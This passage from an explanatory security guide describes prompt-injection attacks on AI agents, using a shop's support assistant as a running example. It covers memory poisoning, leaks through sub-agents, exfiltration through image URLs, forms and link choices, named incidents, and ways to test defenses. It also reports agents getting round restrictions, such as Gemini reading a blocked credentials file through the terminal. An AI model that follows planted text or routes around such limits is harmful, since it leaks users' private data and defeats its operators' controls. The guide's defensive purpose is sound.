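| Output carrying the request | Runs | Runs that reached it | Runs that followed it | Success, all runs | Success, if reached |
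|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 67% |
| Second | 20 | 7 | 4 | 20% | 57% |
| Third | 20 | 7 | 2 | 10% | 29% |
| Fourth | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Most of the fall comes from agents that answered the user early and never read the later outputs. In 13 of the 20 runs with the request in the second output, the agent stopped before reading it. The success rate also falls among agents that did read the text, which might mean that a model partway through a task is harder to divert. But this second fall is based on seven runs, then seven, then four, which are too few to rely on.

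Rashidi also varied the turn budget, the maximum number of turns the harness allows. With budgets of three, five and seven turns, success on the first output was 60%, 60% and 65%, and success on the second and third outputs didn't change. A larger budget made little difference because the agents stopped when they had finished. A smaller one didn't help because a theft takes only two steps, reading something and sending it. A budget tight enough to prevent the theft would also prevent the shop's assistant from answering customers.

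Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the planted requests at any position. At the first position, it called no tools in 9 of 20 runs, so it never saw the planted text. An assistant that avoids its tools is safer mainly because it does less. Only the other 11 runs, in which it called at least one tool and did not obey, count as resistance.

Rashidi suggests cleaning the first tool output, since 12 of the 18 successes occurred there. That share depends on the study's design, in which no task needed more than three tools. A coding agent may make forty calls, and planted text can reach it in the thirtieth output as easily as it reached the study's agents in the second. The suggestion does fit the shop's assistant, because its first output is always the ticket, the one input that any stranger can write, and the courier's page comes second.

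### Finding another way

When a tool call fails, a good agent corrects a wrong date, tries a different search, or reaches a file through another tool. If planted text has redirected the agent, it pursues the attacker's task just as persistently.

In November 2025 the security company PromptArmor demonstrated this on Antigravity, Google's code editor built around AI agents. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, which Willison (2025) covered, describes a user who asks for help adding another company's software to a project and supplies a guide found online. The guide contains a request in tiny type to collect code and credentials. Gemini, the model inside Antigravity, treated the request as part of the task and searched for the credentials.

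By default, Antigravity's file-reading tool could not open files that the project's version-control system was set to ignore, where developers commonly keep passwords. When Gemini met that restriction, it printed the file's contents with a terminal command instead. It then put the credentials and some code into a web address and had a second agent, which controls a browser, open the address. The browser had an allowlist, but the default list included a public service where anyone can set up an address and see the requests sent to it. PromptArmor, acting as the attacker, read the credentials there.

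The restriction failed because it applied to a tool and not to the file. A harness that denied the agent's whole process access to the file would have kept the model from reading it with any tool, and a default allowlist without the logging service would have blocked the last step. PromptArmor describes no fix by Google. The editor already warned users about data theft when they first opened it, which PromptArmor gave as its reason for publishing without reporting the problem to Google first.

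The attack in the demonstration required the user to have turned on the browser feature, though PromptArmor found three other ways to get data out that didn't need it. The recommended settings also let the agent decide when to ask for a person's review. PromptArmor sells protection against this kind of attack and gives no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible in that version of the product, but not how often it would work. Agents can also work around restrictions without an attacker. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) describes Anthropic's October 2026 report that Claude had worked around limits on real websites during tests and internal use.

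The shop should therefore assume that the assistant will try every route its tools provide. If the record lookup is limited to one customer per ticket, but the assistant can reach the same database through a reporting tool, the limit protects very little.

### New actions and altered arguments

In the hijacked run at the start of this section, the assistant makes calls that the customer's question did not require. An attacker can also redirect the assistant without changing which calls it makes. Suppose planted text on the courier's page gives a false contact address for the parcel. The assistant still looks up one customer, fetches one page and sends one email with the correct news about the wheel, but the email goes to the wrong address.

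He and colleagues divide attacks along similar lines. In a control-flow attack, the attacker's goal requires tools that the user's task does not, as when a request to summarise emails ends in a bank transfer. In a data-flow attack, the attacker uses only tools that the task needs but manipulates their arguments, the values that the model fills in. Data-flow attacks are generally harder to stop because removing unnecessary tools doesn't prevent them.

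By this definition, almost any theft through the shop's assistant is a data-flow attack, because answering a ticket and stealing a record both take a record lookup and an email. Limiting the assistant to the tools each ticket needs would still leave it with both. Some designs fix the plan before the assistant reads any outside text. That would stop the extra lookups, but planted text could still change the email's recipient if the assistant took the address from the courier's page.

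Whether planted text adds a call or alters an argument also affects what a defender can detect. He et al. propose testing what caused an action by rerunning the step with the outside text modified so it can't act as instructions, then checking whether the model still proposes the same call. A call that planted text added will usually disappear, but a call with an altered argument will remain, with only a value changed. The comparison then has to detect a change such as a different email recipient while ignoring harmless differences, since a model rarely words an email the same way twice.

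He and colleagues deliberately leave one kind of task out of their method. If a user tells an agent to complete the to-do list in a file, a stranger who can edit the file can direct the agent simply by adding an item. He and colleagues treat this as the user's decision to hand over control. The case is more limited when the user asks the agent to let a page determine whether an email goes to Alice or Bob, and an attack that sends the email to Carol still counts as an injection.

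The shop's assistant resembles the to-do list example because its standing task is to do what tickets ask, and anyone can write a ticket. A ticket asking for the details of someone else's order is ordinary fraud, and a model that never obeys injections might still comply. The shop therefore has to decide which tool-call arguments a ticket may set. The ticket can reasonably set the topic of the reply. It should not set the recipient, which the harness can take from the customer record, or choose whose record to open, unless the shop has confirmed who is writing. The customer typed even the address in the record, so a request to change it deserves more care than a question about a parcel.

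### Text that stays in memory

The planted paragraph normally disappears from the context when the run ends. But an agent with memory may save a note about it, and weeks later that note can alter a tool call's argument in a run that contains no other text from the attacker.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) presents an attack called GhostWriter. In the main example, an email falsely tells the agent that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent saves this as a fact. When the user later asks it to email the colleague, it retrieves the note and writes to the attacker. The user's request is genuine and the agent uses the right tool.

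They tested 16 scenarios, delivered by email or calendar invitation, against five published memory designs. Each design ran on four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each agent began with memories from a simulated working week. The planted text ended up in memory about 98% of the time, and the resulting notes then changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time on average.

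The 98% mostly reflects the absence of any filter, since these memory designs save nearly everything. Only the two designs that rewrite what they read before saving it sometimes lost the planted text. The 60% is more informative, and it varied a good deal. The least vulnerable design, ExpeL, acted on the notes at rates between 28% and 63%, depending on the model. It stores past attempts as examples to learn from, and Torres and colleagues think this makes it less likely to treat a false note as an established fact. But when they tried an ordinary injection from a standard benchmark, worded as a command, ExpeL followed it 92% of the time, while most of the other designs almost never did.

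False facts are also much harder to filter out than commands. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to find the injections in their planted texts, it caught 85% of those written as commands and 6% of those written as polite requests or plain statements. A statement that somebody has a new address contains no instruction to detect, and training a model to rank sources of instructions doesn't help either.

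The researchers' defense checks each note before the agent saves it, and can check it again on retrieval. On the middle of its three settings, a model scores each note for origin and type, and the software calculates risk as type × (1 − origin). It rejects notes with a risk of 0.6 or more. An instruction scores 1.0 for type and an email from an untrusted sender scores 0.2 for origin, so an instruction from a stranger has a risk of 0.8 and is rejected. Contact information scores only 0.1 for type, so a stranger's email about a changed address, which is the researchers' example of the attack, has a risk of 0.08 and passes. The software could still reject the note on a second score, for usefulness, but contact addresses are useful to an office assistant. This may be one reason why the middle setting let through at least 70% of the planted notes on GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini.

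The strictest setting checks directly whether a note could change the agent's behaviour. It admitted 15% of notes on average with every model except Llama, where it admitted 77%. With the second check on retrieval, overall attack success fell below 12% for the three stronger models and to about 20% for Llama, and the agents' answers became only slightly less accurate. Torres and colleagues chose the weights in these formulas by intuition. No attacker in the study knew about the defense, so a determined attacker who did would probably do better.

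The study's conditions may also have helped the attack. The researchers wrote both the planted email and the later request meant to trigger it, and the agent had only a week of memories, so it had few other notes to retrieve instead. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* raises a similar doubt about MINJA, an earlier attack in which the attacker talks to the agent directly. MINJA's reported rates, over 95% for storing the text and over 70% for acting on it, came from idealised conditions.

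Larger models have not removed the problem. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) tests an attack named MemGhost, which tries to make an agent write a note without telling the user. The 108 test cases covered three personal agents in real use, including OpenClaw, and six models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and three cheaper ones. MemGhost was more reliable than the seven other attacks tested, and it held up against defenses that filter the input, retrain the model or restrict the surrounding system.

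Memory weakens any defense that examines one run at a time. *PerMIT* (2026) cites an attack called Trojan Hippo, in which text from a single tool call stays in memory until a later session triggers it. The run that brought in the text is over by then, and a check on the new run covers a user's request and the agent's own notes. *PerMIT* also cites work in which shared memory contaminated one user's results with another's without any attack.

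The shop's assistant keeps no memory, and these results are a good reason to be cautious about adding one. A single memory for all tickets would let one stranger's ticket affect the replies to every later customer, and deleting the ticket would not delete the note the assistant had saved from it. If the shop did add memory, it could keep a separate one for each customer, record the source of every note, and never let the assistant take an email address from memory.

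### Spread to other agents

Many agents can start sub-agents, which take on part of a task and often have different tools. The main agent writes the sub-agent's instructions. If planted text gets into those instructions, the sub-agent receives it as part of the task the main agent assigned, even though the text entered the main agent's context as a tool output, the role with the least authority.

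In the Antigravity demonstration, Gemini told the browser agent to open the attacker's address, so the attack did not depend on the browser agent following the hidden text in the guide. Training the browser agent to ignore commands in web pages would not have helped, because the command came from Gemini, the agent directing it.

Delegation can also complete the three conditions when no single agent meets them all. Suppose the shop removes the fetch and email tools from its support assistant and has a person send the replies. It also sets up a research agent that can browse untrusted web pages but has no access to customer records. The assistant still has private data and reads untrusted tickets, but has no outbound channel of its own. If it can ask the research agent to check whether a part fits a customer's bicycle, a planted ticket can get the assistant to include the customer's name and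 address in the question, and the research agent can send them out in a web request.

The shop would therefore have to check for the three conditions across the whole group of agents, treating each agent's tools as available to any agent that can give it a task. It could also limit the messages between agents. If the assistant can send only a part number and a bicycle model, both chosen from the shop's catalogue, the research agent can still answer the question, but the message cannot include an address.

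## Finding the data within reach and the routes by which it can leave

When planted text redirects an agent, the harm depends on what data the agent can open and where it can send that data. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk from the company's own agents into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. According to Anthropic, better models and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as agents get more access. The bicycle shop has little control over how its model responds to a planted paragraph, but it decides which records the assistant can open and which addresses it can contact.

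### A stranger using the user's rights

An agent usually works with the rights of the person or company that set it up. The services it connects to check whether those rights cover a request but not who thought of it, so a stranger who can steer the agent can use rights that nobody gave them. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, where the deputy is a program with more authority than the person who gets it to act. Lan and colleagues point out that in older cases the program traditionally can't tell whom it is working for, whereas an agent can identify its user but can't reliably distinguish what that user wanted from what a web page asked for.

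Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates the problem on GitHub, where programmers keep code in public or private repositories. GitHub's official MCP server lets an agent work with everything in a user's account. The researchers set up an account with several private repositories and one public one. Anyone can file an issue, meaning a bug report or request, in a public repository, and the researchers filed one containing planted text. The account's owner then asked the agent, Claude 4 Opus in the Claude Desktop app, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted text, opened the private repositories, and wrote what it found into a pull request (a proposed code change) in the public repository. Anyone could then read the owner's salary, private project names and plan to move to South America.

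All the tools worked as designed. GitHub received requests to read a private repository and to post in a public one, and the owner was entitled to do both. Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub can't fix this by changing its server, because the problem lies in how the agent combines the requests. A single login gave the agent access to private data, untrusted text and a public place to write.

An outsider can also reach private data through a support ticket. Willison (2026) describes an August 2025 demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs against Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Companies often copy incoming support emails automatically into Jira, a system for tracking work. When a developer asked Cursor to open one of these tickets, the outsider's text could get the agent to look for a secret key in the company's code, which the support desk had no access to, and send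 it out. Cursor called this a known issue and advised users to connect only to MCP servers that access trusted content. Willison thinks this advice is hard to follow because outsiders have so many ways to get text to a model.

Browser agents can have the widest reach. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose office agent, runs commands in an isolated machine but browses with the user's own copy of Chrome, including active logins. The agent can therefore reach whatever the user is logged in to. Researchers at the browser company Brave demonstrated the risk in October 2025 on Fellou, an AI browser. The user asked it only to open a page, but text on the page got it to go to the user's Gmail account and pass on the title of a recent email.

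### Granting less access, for less time

An agent's credentials are a safer guide to what it can reach than its assigned task. A credential is a password, key or token that a program presents to prove its access rights. The agent in the GitHub demonstration was assigned to read issues in one repository, but its credential gave it access to all of them.

Invariant Labs recommends giving an agent access only to the repositories it needs, and enforcing a limit of one repository per session. The limit would have stopped the demonstrated attack, because the agent had already opened the public repository when it tried to read the private ones. However, users would need another way to move code between repositories. The limit also gives no protection when one repository contains both secrets and outsiders' text, such as a private project into which a company copies its customers' bug reports. Invariant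 Labs sells software that enforces such rules, although a developer could build this one into the harness.

A credential can also expire. Pluto Security decoded a network token from Anthropic's service for hosting agents. The token listed the hosts that the session could contact and expired four hours after issue. Expiry limits how long an attacker can use a stolen token, but it does much less against a hijacked agent, which can do its damage within minutes while the token is still valid.

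Keeping the credential away from the agent gives stronger protection. Many harnesses run an agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the computer and the network. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's point that a credential that never enters the sandbox can't leak from it, whether through an attacker, a user or a model that finds a creative way around a restriction. A program outside the sandbox can add the credential to each approved request as it passes. The agent then can't reveal the credential, but it can still use the rights that come with it, so those rights need to be narrow too. If a coding agent must see keys, Willison advises using keys to test accounts with strict spending limits.

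Granting access per task reduces the damage from each successful attack:

expected records lost per planted ticket = P(theft) × records the agent can open in that run

If a planted ticket has a 2% chance of leading to a theft, the invented figure used earlier, and the shop's assistant can open 200 records before the run ends, the shop should expect to lose 4 records per planted ticket. If the harness limited the assistant to one customer's record per ticket, the expected loss would fall to 0.02 records, even if the model followed planted instructions just as often.

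### Images that load by themselves

Many chat windows display images in an answer. The model writes an image's web address, and the user's app requests the image from the server at that address. Because the address can include arbitrary text, the request can deliver private data to whoever runs the server, even if there is no image there. Apps defend against this with a content security policy, which lists the domains the browser may load things from.

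In January 2025 the security company Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a user's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from Aim Labs' account. An outsider sent the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, those instructions got Copilot to put confidential details into the address of an image in its answer. The user's app requested the image immediately. The user didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

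Microsoft had three defenses against this, and each had a gap. A classifier trained to detect injections missed the email because the message read like a request to a human colleague. A filter that removed outside links from answers didn't recognise every way of writing one. The content security policy blocked unfamiliar domains but checked only the first server a request reached. It permitted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other web addresses on request, and that service passed the data to the outsider.

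Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before Aim Labs published it in June, and said it had no evidence that attackers had used it. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips incoming outside content of the links and embedded images the attack used. They call EchoLeak the first known case of injection causing concrete data theft in a live product, but the only people known to have extracted data with it were the researchers who reported it.

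Salesforce had a similar gap in Agentforce, its platform for building agents that work with customer records. The Hacker News (2025) reports that an attacker could plant text in the description field of a form for prospective customers, much like the shop's ticket form. When an employee asked the agent about the new entry, the planted text could get it to look up other customers' details and put them into an image address. The content security policy still allowed a domain whose registration had expired. Noma Security, which found the flaw and named it ForcedLeak, bought the domain for about $5 and received the data on its own server.

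Noma reported this to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. Salesforce recovered the domain and began to enforce a list of trusted addresses on the agent's output. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* dates the enforcement to 8 September. Recovering the domain closed one gap, and the output check should also help if another entry on the browser's list becomes unsafe, provided that Salesforce keeps the list of trusted addresses up to date.

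### Approved services that store what they receive

Superhuman, an email app with an AI assistant, allowed images from docs.google.com. That domain also hosts Google Forms, which can record answers included in a web address, so an image request could submit data to a form for its owner to read. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes a user who asks for a summary of recent mail while an unopened email from an attacker is in the inbox. A single answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails. Other tests leaked the full text of several emails, including financial, legal and medical messages.

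PromptArmor reported the flaw on the night of Friday 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the affected features on Monday, deployed its first patch on Tuesday and patched other parts of its products over the following weeks. Four months later, the same route was open in another company's product. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes how a planted email could get OpenAI's Codex, which had grown from a coding tool into a general office agent, to submit the user's other emails to a stranger's Google form. PromptArmor disclosed the flaw to OpenAI on 21 April 2026, and OpenAI had fixed it by the time PromptArmor published the description a month later.

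Claude Cowork had a gap of this type that didn't involve images. It runs commands in a virtual machine that can contact only a few domains, including the one for Anthropic's API. Customers can upload files to the API, which stores each file in the account whose key comes with the request. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after the product's release in January 2026, shows planted text getting the agent to upload a confidential property file with an attacker's key, so the file ended up in the attacker's account. PromptArmor says that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had already found the weakness in Claude's chat product, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it.

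PromptArmor ran its main demonstration on Claude Haiku, a small model, and also succeeded with the larger Opus 4.5 in a different scenario. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic has since put a proxy, a program that relays network traffic, inside the virtual machine. It accepts only the token issued for that session, so uploads with anyone else's key fail. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch outside content. InfoQ concludes that allowlisting a domain gives the agent every function reachable through it. An inventory of outbound channels should therefore list functions and accounts as well as domain names.

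### Searches, messages to oneself and followed links

A search query sends whatever the agent types to the search company. An attacker usually can't read that company's logs, so a plain search is a poor route for theft, but a search tool that also opens pages is a good one. Superhuman Mail's web search could open any address, and PromptArmor showed that planted text could make it open one that contained text from the user's inbox. No image was involved, so a content security policy would not have helped. Notion, a service for notes and shared documents, has a setting that makes its AI ask for confirmation before web requests. PromptArmor recommends turning it on in advice that followed a separate Notion flaw involving automatically loaded images. The user must then judge every request, which is tiresome for anyone who searches often.

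Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could leak data through messages to the user's own inbox. According to Microsoft's documentation, the agent asks permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams, but PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (May 2026) reports that it didn't ask when the recipient was the user, and that users couldn't change this. The messages could contain images from outside sites, and opening such a message sent a request to the server hosting the image.

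Copilot Cowork could create download links that worked for anyone who had them. Five planted lines in an 81-line skill, which the user had found online and installed, got it to put those links into image addresses. The attacker could then download the documents separately, so the request didn't have to carry them. The attack worked in all five trials. Five trials are few, but if the true success rate were 55%, five successes in a row would happen only about 5% of the time, so the rate was probably higher than that. The stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, leaked more documents because it searched more thoroughly.

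PromptArmor does not describe any fix by Microsoft. It published the problem as a risk of the product's design, and privately disclosed a separate sandbox flaw to the company. It suggests that administrators restrict users' permissions or block file downloads from SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage service. Blocking downloads limits users' work, since they can then view the files only in a browser and can't print them or open them in Word or Excel.

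The route that Ayush Paul found in Claude's chat product in July 2026 is the least obvious. Claude remembers details about users from past conversations and can open web pages. To stop it from putting those memories into an address, Anthropic let the page-opening tool visit only addresses that the user had typed, that a web search had returned, or that were linked from a page it had already opened. Paul built a website on which each page offered a choice of links, one for each letter. By choosing links, Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer without composing an address itself, and Paul could read them in the site's logs. The site showed the planted text only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the page would have seen nothing odd.

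If each page has k links, following m of them can convey up to m × log₂ k bits of information. With 26 links, each choice gives 4.7 bits, or one letter. With 1,000 links, it gives about 10 bits, or two letters. Limiting the number of pages the agent may open therefore slows the leak but does not stop it. In *The Read-Only Lie*, the blogger dyb stresses that the tool could only read pages, not submit anything, which was no protection because reading a page sends its address to whoever runs the site.

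Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally, and it paid him no reward. It closed the route by stopping the tool from following links on the pages it fetches. Claude can now go from a contents page to a chapter only if the user supplies the chapter's address or a search returns it.

### A test for any destination

These channels differ technically, but you can identify each one by asking whether an outsider could later read anything the destination receives. "Later" matters because the message to the user's own inbox leaked only when the user opened it, and a pull request can stay public for years. "Anything" includes the address of a request, the account a file is uploaded to, and even which of several links the agent chose. A destination can leak data even if its owner is reputable. Google wasn't trying to steal anyone's emails, but Google Forms gives the answers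 to whoever owns the form.

OpenAI's help page on Lockdown Mode gives similar advice to administrators who choose which connected apps their staff can use. It rates an app's write actions by who can see the result. Even for a trusted app, it recommends against enabling a write action unless the administrator can confirm that an attacker won't see its effects. Actions whose results only trusted people can see are a medium risk. Reading from a trusted app carries a lower risk of sending data out, though the agent may read the very data an attacker wants to steal.

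It can be hard to tell whether data could leave through a service with many functions. A company that lets its agent use a document-sharing service would need to know whether documents can be public or load images, whether the service notifies people outside the company, and whether someone else's credentials work there. Permitting one function, such as reading a particular folder, is often easier than establishing that a whole domain is safe.

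### Counting requests instead of reading answers

An operator can also record what leaves. In *Silent Egress* (February 2026), Lan and colleagues did this with a web-reading agent, judging each attack by whether a request reached the attacker's server. The agent ran on the model Qwen2.5 7B, and the private data was a made-up secret key. The planted text was in the page's title, its description for search engines, its body or the text of a link. The agent reached the page either directly or through a chain of redirects, and the planted text asked for the secret either whole or in four pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

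All or part of the key leaked in 423 of the 480 runs (88%). In 120 control runs with harmless pages, no request reached the attacker's server. When the planted text asked for the whole key, the attack succeeded in 238 of 240 runs, and the text's position in the page hardly mattered. When it asked for the key in pieces, the attack succeeded in 185 of 240, probably because the model had to keep track of more steps. An attacker might still prefer pieces, because a filter that looks for keys in outgoing requests may not recognise a four-character fragment.

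Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their setup favored the attacker. The secret was already in the context, the system prompt contained only the format for tool calls, and the page's text arrived unfiltered. They argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because such models follow instructions better. The low rates for recent Claude models make this doubtful as a general rule, though Opus 4.7's thorough search in Copilot Cowork fits it. The study's comparison of defenses, with 30 runs per row, is more useful to the shop.

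| Defense | Agent tried to send the secret | Secret got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 67% | 67% |
| Markers around the page's text | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and markers | 57% | 57% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious addresses and redirects | 83% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |

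The warning and the markers work only by influencing the model's behavior, and they mostly failed, whether used alone or together. The markers had no effect, but similar ones helped considerably in experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, so their effect evidently varies a lot between setups. The agent tried to send the secret every time, but the allowlist worked because the harness blocked the request.

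The last three rows are less convincing. The filter for suspicious addresses blocked any address whose path contained the word "collect", which was in the researchers' own example of an attacker's address. The filter for random-looking strings blocks a request when the variety of its characters reaches a threshold of 4 bits per character. The example key that Lan and colleagues print scores about 3.85, so the filter would have let it through. This filter acts on outgoing requests, so it shouldn't affect whether the model tries to send one, yet attempts fell from 100% to zero. The researchers suggest that the model avoided such strings because of the monitoring, but they don't describe how it could have known about it. Something else probably changed between those runs, so the zeros for the two content filters are weak evidence that such filters work.

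Logs of outgoing requests are still useful. They were easy to interpret in the laboratory because the researchers knew which server belonged to the attacker. The shop would not know that, so it would have to work out which requests had no business reason. This is manageable for an assistant that contacts three couriers but much harder for an agent that browses freely.

### What fixed limits cost

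Limits that the harness or network enforces apply whatever the model decides. They also block some legitimate work, and each leaves some gap.

A domain allowlist is the simplest of these. The user loses access to every site that isn't on it, and somebody has to add new sites and remove old ones, as Salesforce discovered. Data can still leave through any permitted domain that stores or forwards what it receives. In the Antigravity demonstration, Google's default list included a public request-logging service. Lan and colleagues add that attackers can break into a legitimate site or use one that redirects elsewhere. An allowlist also covers only the traffic that passes through it. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that Claude Cowork's web search and page-fetching tools bypass its network controls. Anthropic documents this, but it is easy to miss.

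Banning addresses that the model composes lets the agent read much more of the web. In September 2025 Anthropic released a page-fetching tool for developers that fetches only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation. Under this rule, an agent can't put a tracking number into a courier's address or change the page number to see more results. Willison considered this the most protective of the tool's default rules about addresses, but noticed that the tool accepts addresses from user messages, where many applications paste text from strangers. If the bicycle shop passed each ticket to the model as a user message, a link in the ticket would count as approved. Such a link can carry only what its author already knew, because the model can't add anything to it. But a list of links would let the agent convey information by choosing among them, as Paul's website did. Developers can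 also give the tool a list of permitted domains, which Willison considers much stronger protection, provided that none of those domains can be used to pass data out.

Lockdown Mode closes the most routes by which data can leave ChatGPT. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026) and extended it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT reads only copies of web pages that OpenAI has already stored, so opening a page sends nothing to the site's owner. The mode also turns off deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources, and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites. It blocks images from the web, file downloads for data analysis, and network access for code that ChatGPT writes in its editing window. Users may get stale or missing search results and can't have ChatGPT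 make a purchase or check a live page. They can turn the mode off for a single chat, which makes it less of a burden but leaves that chat without its protection.

Lockdown Mode doesn't keep planted text out, and it doesn't affect network access in Codex. On personal accounts, it blocks live access to connected apps where that access conflicts with its protections. In managed workspaces, administrators choose which apps remain available, so an app that posts to a public channel could still leak data. OpenAI also warns that unforeseen combinations of features may leak data. The Decoder reported that when the mode first became widely available, OpenAI's accompanying answers described injection as "not currently a major risk". The current help page omits that description and calls injection a known security risk.

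Lockdown Mode would be a poor fit for the shop's assistant, which has to send emails and check live tracking pages. The shop can instead allow the few outbound actions it needs and block the rest. Lockdown Mode better suits a lawyer or executive who wants help with confidential documents and can temporarily do without the web.

### The support assistant's reach and routes

The assistant can currently read every customer record, because the lookup tool accepts any email address and returns the whole record. To answer the customer with the late wheel, it needs the order, the courier's name, the tracking number and an address to reply to, but not the phone number or the customer's orders from previous years. When a ticket arrives, the harness could issue a credential that opens only the order the ticket concerns and expires when the run ends. The shop would then have to ask for an order number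 on its form, and an employee would have to handle tickets without one.

The next list covers everything the assistant sends out. It includes email and web requests, the two obvious outbound channels among the four tools, and also anything the assistant writes that other people's software displays.

| Route | What an outsider could read | Limit in the harness | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
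| Email to any recipient | The whole message | Take the recipient from the order the ticket concerns | Writing to couriers, or to a customer's new address, without an employee |
| Images and links in an email | Data in their addresses, when the customer's app loads the image or the customer clicks the link | Send plain text, with links only from a fixed set of templates | Product photos and more attractive emails |
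| Fetching a web page | The address requested, and the choice among links | Build the address from the stored courier and tracking number, and follow no links | Reading other pages that customers link to |
| Note to staff | Data in an image address, when an employee opens the note | Show notes as plain text | Very little |

The first limit can fail if a developer restricts replies to whoever filed the ticket. This rules out outside addresses, but the attacker who planted the text may have filed the ticket and would then receive the reply. Restricting the recipient helps only if the assistant also can't open anyone else's record. With both limits in place, an attacker who files a ticket about their own order gets their own details back. If they file it about someone else's order, the reply goes to that customer, who already knows what is in it.

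The fetch tool also needs more than an allowlist of couriers. If a courier's website has a contact form or lets visitors leave delivery instructions, it may store what it receives where others can see it, as Google Forms did. If the harness builds the URL from the courier's name and the tracking number, the model can't add its own text to the request. The assistant then ignores the tracking link in the ticket, which it doesn't need if the order already has the number.

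Even with these limits, planted text on a courier's page could get the assistant to email a customer from the shop's real address with a false claim, such as that a delivery fee is due. The fixed set of links would keep the email from pointing to a fraudulent payment page, but the email could still include a phone number to call. To prevent that, the shop would have to check the text of the emails or allow the assistant to send only a few standard messages about deliveries.

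## Testing how often planted instructions succeed

Even with limits on what the bicycle shop's assistant can open and whom it can email, a planted ticket could still do harm. The risk depends on how often the model obeys planted text after reading it, which is the second factor in the chain that leads to a theft. The shop can measure this rate, but the result depends heavily on how it runs the test.

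### Building a test

The shop can run a copy of its assistant on invented customers, with an email tool that records messages instead of sending them. Each scenario, or test case, then needs:

- an ordinary task, such as answering a ticket about a late wheel;
- a goal for the attacker, such as getting another invented customer's record sent to an outside address;
- a place for the planted text where an outsider could really write, such as the ticket, a delivery note or the courier's page;
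- a rule for what counts as success;
- a number of attempts;
- a check on whether the assistant still answers the customer.

The shop should also run every scenario without the planted text, to see whether the assistant makes the same mistake anyway. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) counted an attack as successful only if the agent kept a made-up secret safe when it read a clean page and leaked it when it read the altered one.

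The measured success rate can vary considerably with the rule for success. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), two judges scored the same 14,560 runs of an agent. They found similar rates of full success (5.6% and 5.3%) but different rates of partial compliance (2.0% and 7.3%). Counting both outcomes, planted text influenced the agent in 7.6% of runs according to the first judge and 12.6% according to the second. The first judge found another 21.6% of runs in which the planted text reached the model and the agent neither refused outright nor moved measurably towards the attacker's goal. The paper recommends that people review such runs.

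For the shop, an attack fully succeeds if the agent emails another customer's details to an outside address, and partly succeeds if the agent looks up a customer the ticket doesn't concern. A program can check for both in the harness's record of tool calls. It should flag any recipient who isn't in the order as well as search outgoing messages for the invented customer's name, because the search can miss data sent in fragments or altered form.

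The last item on the list guards against a misleading result, since an agent that does nothing can't leak anything. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download), with ten others. One of these, Nemotron 3 Ultra, followed planted instructions in only 1.2% of runs on one test. But it completed just 61% of its tasks on that test when nobody was attacking it, and 22% on a second test. Reflection warns that the model's low rate is partly due to not acting at all.

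The measured rate of task completion also depends on how the work is judged. In INFUSE, Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini completed 77.5% of tasks without an attack and 62.6% with one when a model judged the work. Under automatic tests, the rates were 37.5% and 31.7%. Attacks lowered completion by both methods, but the rates without an attack were far apart. The shop should pick one method and keep to it.

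### Why fixed tests became too easy

Early benchmarks used static attacks, meaning texts that researchers wrote in advance and used unchanged on every model. AgentDojo (2024) gives an agent simple tools and plants one of these texts in a tool's output. InjecAgent, from the same year, works in a similar way and covers more kinds of harm. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading models stopped following the instructions in these texts during 2025.

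A score near zero on such a benchmark may mean only that the model recognises familiar attacks, which Ye and colleagues believe is how current models mostly resist. Testing with adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to how the target behaves, helps to check this. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues used a language model to keep altering attacks on twelve published defenses, and success rates rose from nearly 0% to over 90%. The defenses' original scores were accurate only for attackers who never changed their approach.

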